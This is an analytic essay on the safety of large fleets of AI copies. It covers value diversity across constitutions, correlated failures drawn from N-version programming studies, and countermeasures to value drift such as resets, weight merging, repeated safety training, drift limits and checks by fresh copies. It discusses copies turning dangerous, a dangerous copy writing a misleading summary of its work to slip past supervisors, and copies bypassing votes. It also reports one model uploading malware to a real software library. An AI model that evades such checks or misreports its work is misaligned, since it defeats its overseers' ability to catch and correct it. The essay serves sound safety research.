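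Giving copies different values can make a catastrophe less or more likely, depending on whether their flaws are independent and how many dangerous copies it would take to cause one. Suppose a company gives one constitution to all 10,000 copies, and there is a 1% chance that it contains an unnoticed flaw that makes every copy dangerous. If the company instead writes 100 constitutions, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, and gives each one to 100 copies, the expected number of dangerous copies is still 100. But the chance of at least 1,000 dangerous copies, which would now take ten flawed constitutions, falls from 1% to about one in 13 million. If 100 dangerous copies could cause a catastrophe, however, the change raises the risk from 1% to 63%, because one flawed constitution would be enough.

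The company would probably also miss more flaws, because its testing budget would be split 100 ways. If each constitution had a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least 1,000 dangerous copies would be 2.8%, which is higher than with a single well-tested constitution. The two plans are equally likely to produce at least 1,000 dangerous copies when each of the 100 constitutions has a little over a 4% chance of a flaw. Even then, the varied fleet would contain more than 400 dangerous copies on average.

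Some variety exists already because each company writes its own document, and Carlsmith welcomes this because it lets users choose among approaches. But the variety is narrow. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 leading models and 1,649 Americans made trade-offs between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. The models' priorities covered only about 2% of the range that people's priorities did. No model put helpfulness or autonomy first, so 37% of the people had no model that shared their top priority. In five of the six model families the study followed over time, newer versions gave autonomy less weight. If companies revise their models in the same direction, they could also end up sharing a mistake.

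But some of the AIs people want may be unsafe. One that puts its user's autonomy above everything else, for example, might endanger other people. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) therefore defends variety only under certain conditions: ethical minimums that no AI can override, a record of every change, the ability to reverse changes, and extra checks on high-risk actions. It treats convergence on one standard as sufficient for safety but not necessary. It also grants that a varied fleet needs more monitoring, and that only evidence can settle whether the benefits justify the extra monitoring.

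Convergence is enough only if the standard is good and the training instils it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude prioritizes safety and a few absolute rules mainly because "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". A company with 100 constitutions would probably put the same absolute rules in all of them. That seems wise, but every copy would then share any loophole in those rules.

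### Rare saints and rare destroyers

A more formal attempt to find the right amount of variety comes from an essay about people. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many people should share power after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves very quickly. It calls these people powerholders, assumes they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen humans do, and sorts them into types:

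- Bodhisattvas have the correct values, whatever those turn out to be, and want to use as many resources as possible to pursue them.
- Rivals want just as many resources for something incompatible.
- Easygoers are content with a good life nearby and don't care what happens to distant galaxies.
- Destroyers would wreck everything if they could.

The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way, so the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the distant galaxies cheaply. If there is even one destroyer, the future's value is zero. Otherwise, it is the bodhisattvas' share of those galaxies, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

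When few people hold power, probably none of them is a bodhisattva, so each extra person adds a chance of getting one. Once there are enough people to expect several bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more barely changes the bodhisattvas' expected share, but each extra person still adds a chance of a destroyer.

How soon that outweighs the gain depends on how common destroyers are, which nobody knows. Forethought's guess, which it calls wild, is between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million, spread log-uniformly, so the rate is as likely to lie between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 as between one in 10 million and one in 100 million. For a known rate d, the chance of at least one destroyer among N people is about 1 − exp(−Nd), the same formula as for dangerous copies. The second column below averages this chance over that range of d. The third column uses one of Forethought's examples,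 in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected share of the best possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 31% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 22% |

With these rates, the best number is a little under 20,000. Forethought puts it at about 10,000 under its own assumptions. The chance that a million people include a destroyer is only 56% because the rate is so uncertain. They would probably include one only if the rate is in the upper half of its range. Using the average rate instead, about one in 92,000, would make a destroyer seem practically certain.

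Forethought gives the destroyers less weight than the other parts of its analysis because it doubts that one person could destroy so much. It expects the other powerholders to see the danger coming and to demand verifiable commitments, for example before they let a possible destroyer leave the solar system. It also counts other benefits of diversity. Powerholders who argue with equals may correct their own values, and a large group can jointly fund things that everyone values a little. With all these factors included, the best number of powerholders in its models is 10,000 to a million, and it suspects that the true best number is higher. But its estimate of how common bodhisattvas are runs from one in four to one in a million, so the essay's reasoning is more useful than its totals.

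### When the actors are copies

The model counts separate draws from the range of human values. Copies with the same constitution are close to a single draw, so the model should be applied to the number of value sets, not the number of copies. If 10,000 copies share 100 constitutions evenly, and destroyers are as rare among constitutions as Forethought guesses they are among people, the chance that at least one constitution produces destroyers is about 0.1%. If every copy drifted to values of its own, the chance of at least one destroyer would be about 9%. But with shared constitutions, a bad one would produce 100 destroyers at once.

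Most of the benefit also disappears, because a bodhisattva does good in the model by owning resources, and a copy that books freight owns nothing. Unusually good values would only lead such a copy to book freight honestly. The closest thing to a bodhisattva in a fleet is a copy that would expose a plot among the others, since one honest copy can be enough to do so.

Suppose one value set in 100 produces such copies, and a good outcome requires at least one of these sets in the fleet and no destroyers. With Forethought's destroyer rates, the best number of value sets is about 700, which gives a 99% chance of both. Beyond that, more variety adds more danger than protection. If the other copies could contain a lone destroyer, there would be no reason to stop at 700.

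People's values are also largely outside anyone's control, while a developer can test a value set, limit what its copies can access, and withdraw it. This should make destroyers rarer among planned copies than among people. That might not hold for copies that have drifted for years, because their developer tested only their starting state.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

The calculations for 100 constitutions relied on the assumption that each one had an independent chance of a flaw. Software engineers once made a similar assumption in N-version programming, where several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The hope is that working separately will also make their mistakes independent.

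In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

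The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed together. Shared teaching doesn't explain the excess, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

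Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The specification didn't cause either mistake. The students had also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

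In the same data, variety helped, though much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A randomly chosen version failed on average 702 times in the million cases. Among three randomly chosen versions, at least two failed on the same case about 37 times on average. A majority vote would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 600 if the failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Les Hatton with the more general finding that several versions can still make a system usefully more reliable when their failures aren't independent.

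Students wrote these programs, which were short and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. A more basic problem is that testing can't justify assuming independence where it matters most, in software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and found the other arguments for independence too weak to replace testing. The same problem applies to a fleet in which each copy must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming dangerous.

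The finding also holds for programs that language models write. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems in five programming languages. Solutions from the same model were very similar. Different models wrote more varied solutions, but mixing them helped only partly, and failures still weren't independent.

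It is harder to catch faults by giving copies different values than by running different programs. The Swedish railways once used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Two correct programs should always agree, so any disagreement was a sign of a fault. Two copies with different but acceptable values will sometimes disagree when neither is at fault, so an owner who paused the work at every disagreement would pause it often, and each disagreement would be weaker evidence of a fault.

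### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. In their model, some inputs are harder than others. Let q be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. One program's overall failure rate is the average of q over all inputs. On any single input, two programs written separately fail independently, so they both fail with probability q², and their overall rate of joint failure is the average of q²:

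average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than that, even if their programmers never met. The same formula describes a developer who doesn't know p, except that here the difficulty of the situation varies.

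Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and a constitution written by a competent person leads its copies to do something dangerous in one hard situation out of ten, and never in an easy one. Each constitution then fails in one situation in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two constitutions would both fail in one situation in a million. But because they fail only in hard situations, they both fail in one in 10,000, assuming their failures are independent within those situations.

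Choosing authors or methods that have trouble with different situations works better. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by two different methods, whose chances of failing on a given input are q₁ and q₂. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two averages plus the covariance of q₁ and q₂. If one method tends to fail where the other doesn't, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, if the second constitution's hard situations were a different 1%, the two would never fail together.

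Planned diversity has one clear advantage over N-version programming, because a hundred constitutions are a hundred different specifications. The 27 programmers all worked from one specification, and later research by Peter Bishop identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of shared faults. The constitutions may differ less than they appear to, though. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one person wrote all the specifications, using three specification languages, and they call the independence "syntactic only". Constitutions that one team drafted in one month could have the same weakness.

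Some situations will be hard for almost any constitution. Semafor gives the example of an AI told to lie. If its constitution has rules on both honesty and following instructions, the AI has to break one of them.

Other failures begin with a false belief rather than with values. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly persuaded itself that it was working with a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library, which arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules. The malware was removed within an hour. A copy with different values might have made the same mistake and reasoned from it in the same way. Varied constitutions would protect against this kind of failure only if some of them made copies more cautious about acting on such beliefs.

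*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends variety at more than one level. Developers can give agents that run on the same model very different outlooks, train models on different data, or build them on different architectures. The paper predicts that errors will be far less correlated between architectures. This sounds plausible, but the two differently designed agents that sorted network traffic still made strongly correlated errors because they had learned from the same records. Deeper variety also costs more, since giving copies different prompts is almost free but a second architecture requires a second training run. A company that starts 10,000 copies of one model to avoid repeating its training may be reluctant to pay for that second run.

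### When a worse value set is worth including

Giving some copies worse values can make sense if those copies tend to fail at different times from the others. Investors likewise often hold some of a riskier asset because its losses tend to come at different times from those of their safer ones.

Suppose a company has tested value set A thoroughly and thinks there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw in it would make every copy with those values dangerous. The company has had less time to test value set B and puts that chance at 3%. Assume harm grows with the square of the number of dangerous copies, because they help one another, so half a fleet does a quarter of the damage of a whole one. The table gives the expected harm, as a percentage of what a whole dangerous fleet would do, under three assumptions about how often the two flaws occur together.

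| Share of copies with B | Flaws are independent | Half of the cases with a flaw in A also have one in B | B is flawed whenever A is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| All | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

If flaws in A and B are independent, expected harm is lowest when about a quarter of the copies get B. It is then 24% lower than if every copy had A, even though B is three times as likely to be flawed. Giving B to half the copies is no safer than giving A to all of them. B helps less as the flaws overlap more, and if B is flawed whenever A is, giving it to even a few copies increases expected harm.

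With this kind of harm, a small share of B helps as long as B is sometimes sound when A is flawed, no matter how bad B is otherwise. The best share shrinks as B gets worse. If B had a 10% chance of a flaw, independent of A's, the best share would be about 8%, and using it would reduce expected harm by only about 8%.

The result depends on dangerous copies doing more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. If harm simply added up, putting a quarter of the copies on B would raise expected harm by half, from 1% to 1.5%. If one dangerous copy were enough for a catastrophe, any mixture would be almost four times as risky as A alone, because a flaw in either set would cause one.

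If the threshold is above 5,000 dangerous copies, an even split between A and B lowers the risk from 1% to 0.03%, provided the flaws are independent. If the threshold is 3,000, the same split raises the risk to about 4%, because either half would be enough. Splitting the fleet reduces the risk only if each value set's share stays below the threshold, and the company doesn't know the threshold.

The company also can't measure how often the flaws overlap. Each value set is either flawed or sound, so there is only one case to observe, and all three percentages are judgements. The experiment with the 27 programs suggests that having separate authors write the value sets isn't enough to justify the independent column. If the company can't tell which column applies, giving B to a tenth of the copies is still a reasonable option, provided it is confident that dangerous copies are worse together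 and that a few of them can't cause a catastrophe. This lowers expected harm by 15% in the best column and raises it by only 2% in the worst.

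## Does resetting or merging copies lower the risk?

An owner could try to keep every copy close to the original that passed the tests, instead of giving copies different values on purpose. If learning on the job corrupts copies, this lowers p, the chance that a copy becomes dangerous. But it makes the copies more alike, so the remaining failures tend to happen at the same time, and it limits the learning that makes the copies worth running.

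### Resets to a saved state

Suppose the owner restores every copy to its saved state every T days over a period of H days. How much this lowers the risk depends on the hazard, a copy's daily chance of becoming dangerous.

If the hazard is a constant h, a copy picks up a risk of about hT between two resets, and the period contains H/T such intervals. The expected number of times that one of the N copies becomes dangerous is:

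N × (H/T) × hT = NhH

With a constant hazard, the time between resets, T, cancels out, because a copy is as likely to go wrong on the day after a reset as on the day before it.

Now suppose each reset takes the hazard back to zero, and it then rises in proportion to time, reaching ct after t days. The risk over one interval is the area of a triangle with base T and height cT, which is cT²/2, so the expected number becomes:

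N × (H/T) × cT²/2 = NcTH/2

Halving T now halves the number of failures. In the example fleet of 10,000 copies, each hazard is set to make an average of one copy dangerous in 364 days without resets. The rising hazard for each copy then grows by about 1.5 in a billion every day. The last column assumes that copies fail independently.

| Days between resets | Expected failures, constant hazard | Expected failures, rising hazard | Chance of at least one, rising hazard |
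| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 364 (no resets) | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 182 | 1 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 91 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 28 | 1 | 0.077 | 7.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.019 | 1.9% |

Resets help somewhat even if the hazard is constant, because they remove dangerous copies that nobody has noticed. With 28-day resets, a copy that turns dangerous runs for two more weeks on average, and the average number of dangerous copies running at once falls from 0.5 to 0.04. This helps a lot if a catastrophe needs many dangerous copies at once, but hardly at all if one copy can cause it within hours.

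Resets could also increase the risk. If copies are easiest to corrupt in their first weeks and the hazard rate falls with the square root of a copy's age, weekly resets would produce about seven times as many failures over a year as no resets.

A rising hazard seems most likely if values drift in small steps, because a copy then starts some way from danger and needs time to get there. Suppose values wander at random and one copy in 10,000 becomes dangerous within a year. Resetting copies every six months instead of every year would then lower the yearly risk by a factor of about 1,300, provided the drift still follows a bell curve at such extremes. But one persuasive argument might change a copy's mind in a minute, on any day, and resets would not make that less common.

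A reset also cannot remove a flaw in the saved state. Suppose a tenth of p comes from shared causes and the rest from drift, whose hazard rises the longer a copy runs. Resetting every 28 days cuts p to about a sixth of its old value. Shared causes then account for 59% of the remaining p, so the correlation between copies rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. The chance that the whole fleet fails together stays the same.

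### What a reset throws away

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and treats frequent resets as one of the main defences against drift. It also acknowledges that AI systems couldn't act competently in the world if all of them were constantly reset, and that resets would be a serious ethical problem if the AIs have minds that matter morally.

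To estimate roughly how much competence resets lose, suppose a new copy does half as much work as an experienced one and catches up steadily over 90 days. Without resets, it averages 94% of full output over the year. With 28-day resets, it averages 58%, so the owner needs about 16,200 copies to do the work of 10,000. If the hazard is rising, the larger fleet still has about 0.12 expected failures a year, compared with one without resets. If the hazard is constant, it has 1.6, so the resets increase the risk.

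An owner would therefore like to restore a copy's values and keep its knowledge. One way to do this with a language model is to store its lessons as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that does ten tasks a day and writes about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of notes on each. It could work for 50 days before the notes filled the space available, and by then a newer model could inherit the notes and compress them. People can read notes, which makes them easier to check than changed weights. But the debt-collecting copy's notes might record that frightened people pay sooner, and its replacement would start with that lesson.

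Partial resets can also leave the drift in place. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift, a change in how a model presents itself, in 23 models given long coding sessions. Compacting the session, which replaces most of the text with a summary, didn't reliably reset the drift. The benchmark didn't test whether all 23 models would drift as much in their own sessions.

Notes would probably not be enough for brain-like AGI. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Byrnes, who thinks a system that learns only through text in its context can't invent whole new fields. If an AI's knowledge is in its weights, its values may be mixed up with that knowledge. Forethought notes that learning might leave an AI's values unchanged if they were stored separately, for example as an explicit formula. Human values, however, seem to be spread across heuristics, intuitions and habits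 of thought.

The owner could instead update the saved state by thoroughly testing a copy that has learned a lot and resetting the others to match it. This also makes testing useful again, since an evaluation of a fixed system holds only until the next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. But if the tests miss some drift, every copy will have it, and the next saved state will build on it.

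### Averaging what copies have learned

Merging combines separately trained models by arithmetic on their weights, usually by averaging the changes that training made to each. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested how merging affects emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training, in models trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. When they merged one of these models in equal parts with a model trained on something harmless, about 1% of the broad misalignment remained. When they merged the medical and financial models, 92–95% remained.

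For a fleet of copies, this suggests that averaging removes drift that only one copy has and preserves drift that copies share. How much it removes depends on the proportions. When only a quarter of the mixture came from the harmless model, 51% of the misalignment survived in one model family and 30% in the other. Averaging also removed less of the bad advice than of the broad misalignment. In one mixture with 40% from the harmless model, the model kept 37% of its bad medical behaviour but only 10% of its broad misalignment. An inspector who asked only general questions could easily clear a model that still gave dangerous medical advice.

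*AlignMerge* (2025) describes earlier, more pessimistic results from Hammoud and colleagues. A single misaligned model could dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while barely changing its scores on ordinary tasks. These results may differ from Zhou and Rodolà's because of the merging methods, or because Hammoud's group measured toxic answers and resistance to attack. Zhou and Rodolà merged only two models at a time, and only small sets of added weights, so their 1% figure is weak evidence about a merge of 10,000 copies.

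Suppose one copy in a fleet of 10,000 is dangerous, and the owner merges them all and loads the result into every copy. Let s be the probability that the merged state inherits the dangerous values. Afterwards either every copy is dangerous or none is, so the expected number of dangerous copies is 10,000 × s. Merging lowers that number only if s is below one in 10,000. If s is 1%, the expected number rises from one to 100, although the chance of having any dangerous copy falls from certainty to 1%. Merging therefore lowers the risk if one dangerous copy is enough to cause the harm (k = 1), but raises it if the harm takes 1,000 of them (k = 1,000), because a single dangerous copy posed almost no risk of that harm before the merge. Merging within teams of 100 would limit one bad merge to 100 copies.

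Averaging also dilutes useful learning. In another experiment, Zhou and Rodolà merged two models that had each learned a different way of reading another model's internal activity. The merged versions recovered a secret word from that activity at most 12.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for a model trained on both tasks together. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) compared all pairs among 70 image-recognition models and found that merging helped when training had changed both models in similar directions. The benefit shrank when the changes had little in common, as would probably be the case if one copy spent a year scheduling surgeries and another spent it collecting debts.

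An owner could also merge each copy with the original instead of with other copies, which partly resets the copy and keeps its drift from reaching the others. *SafeMERGE* does this one layer at a time (a layer is one of a network's successive processing stages), blending in the original safe model's layer only where the copy's layer has moved away from safe behaviour.

### Repeating the value training

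Further training can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then programming. Its safety score, which combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. When they made safety examples 10% of the training data in each round, the score ended at 64.8.

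The paper's own method did much better, with a final score of 85.2. It estimates which directions of change in the weights affect safety and largely removes them from each update. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and gives it a short course of safety training if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. The model needed this training three times in 15 rounds. The model scored 61.4 on the new subjects, against 62.7 with unrestricted training.

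The type of value training matters as much as the amount. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using the same 500 stored examples while a model learned three tasks in a row. In one, the model practised ideal answers, and in the other, it practised matching the original model's outputs. For a Mistral model, the changes from the original were, in percentage points:

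| Training on stored examples | Harmful requests it complied with | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| The original's outputs | −5.4 | +5.1 |

A copy that practised ideal answers every night might become so cautious that a hospital couldn't use it. Its owner might not notice at first, because task scores stayed about the same in these experiments. Matching the original avoids this problem but also preserves the original's mistakes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that, of several ways to prevent forgetting, matching stored outputs best balanced safety and usefulness, even when some of the training data was harmful.

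Without such training, the amount of erosion depended on the order of the tasks, and much of the variation appeared after the last task. If that holds for deployed copies, two copies with the same experience in a different order could end up with different values, and recent jobs might affect them more than old ones.

All these tests used small models and measured behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. A dangerous copy could refuse them too, so the scores are weak evidence of how much repeated training would lower p. Training the copies on the same material would also raise the correlation between them.

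### Limits on how far a copy may change

An owner can also limit how much a copy's learning changes it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which let a system drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. A limit would let a copy keep what it has learned, whereas a reset discards it. If the rising hazard in the reset table stopped rising after 28 days because the copy had reached its limit, the fleet would have about 0.15 expected failures a year, twice as many as with 28-day resets but far fewer than with neither measure.

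One common way to limit how far a copy drifts is to penalize it during training for answers that the original would have been unlikely to give. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this penalty prevented emergent misalignment but also kept models from properly learning an artificial arithmetic task that called for unusual answers. The penalty applies equally to every departure from the original, whether it is a bad value or a new skill. The paper also cites work showing that misalignment spreads again after brief training without the penalty, so a copy that never stops learning would always need it.

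The best overall results came from mixing in safety examples to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. Another method steers the model towards an "evil" persona during training so that the training itself doesn't shift it that way. This worked in ordinary fine-tuning but could stop a model from learning at all when it was trained with rewards. A brain-like AGI would learn largely from rewards, so the method may not work for it.

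An owner can also limit which experiences a copy learns from. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the training examples that changed a model's weights the most did the most damage to its safety. Leaving those examples out protected the model while it still learned its tasks. An owner could similarly have a copy learn only from actions that a monitor has approved.

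Limiting how far a copy's internals move from the original's is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the internal direction that language models seem to use for refusing requests. Models that practised ideal answers had this direction turn further from the original's than models trained to match outputs, but they complied with fewer harmful requests. So a copy could stay close to the original by an internal measure and still behave worse than one that had moved further.

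Limits on how far copies can drift also assume that the original's values are the right ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes alignment after deployment as a balance between following people's current preferences and staying loyal to previously approved behaviour. It adds that people's idea of good behaviour changes, so a stronger tie to the past makes old mistakes last longer.

### Comparing copies with the original and with one another

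Computers already protect stored data by comparing copies of it. If each of three stored copies of a digit has an independent 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. Forethought explains that the same method works for computation. Several machines perform each step, and the most common result feeds into the next one. The hardware needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

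An owner could therefore keep the saved original intact almost indefinitely. But error correction only ensures that the computer runs the program correctly, and a copy's values can drift even when it does, as when the debt-collecting copy learns to press frightened people harder.

Forethought suggests countering this kind of drift by having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a decision independently, then following the majority. This removes effectively random drift, but not drift that most of the copies share.

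Comparison with the original avoids this particular problem. Before a high-stakes decision, the owner could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each with the facts in a different order, and let them discuss the case. Forethought gives three signs that an experienced copy has drifted:

- Its wishes plainly contradict values that the owner has stated clearly.
- A fresh copy that hears an honest summary of its reasoning is sure that it has broken a rule.
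- Its judgement depends on things that it agrees shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Fresh copies could also supervise experienced ones on long jobs. They may not know whether every action is wise, but they could block the catastrophic ones. This requires an honest summary of the job so far, and a dangerous copy would want to write that summary itself. The experienced copy may also have good reasons that take months of background to understand, so the owner would have to either overrule it or trust it. All the fresh copies would share any flaw in the original.

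Forethought thinks that an institution using such methods could more likely than not eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. But it is describing a dominant institution that can accept slow and inefficient safeguards, and that could even halt technological progress to avoid situations its values don't cover. A company that rents out copies to book freight has competitors, so it would probably find such safeguards harder to accept.

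The table sums up the effect of each measure on N, p, correlation and k, and what it does to the copies' work.

| Measure | N | p | Correlation | k | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resets to the original | Higher, because each copy does less work | Lower if the hazard rises with time, unchanged if it is constant | Higher, because mostly shared flaws remain | Higher, because a dangerous copy has less time to prepare | Much lower in jobs that take months to learn |
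| Merging all copies | Unchanged | Lower for one copy's own drift if little of it survives, unchanged for shared drift | Close to 1 after each merge | Unchanged | Lower if the jobs differ |
| Repeated value training | Unchanged | Probably lower | Higher if all copies use the same material | Unchanged | Lower if copies start refusing harmless requests |
| Limits on change | Unchanged | Lower for gradual drift | Higher | Unchanged | Lower for tasks unlike the original's training |
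| Majority votes among working copies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher if no copy can bypass the vote | Slower decisions |
| Checks by fresh copies of the original | Higher, because checkers are copies too | Unchanged | Unchanged among workers, near 1 among checkers | Higher if no copy can bypass the check | Slower decisions, and some good ideas blocked |
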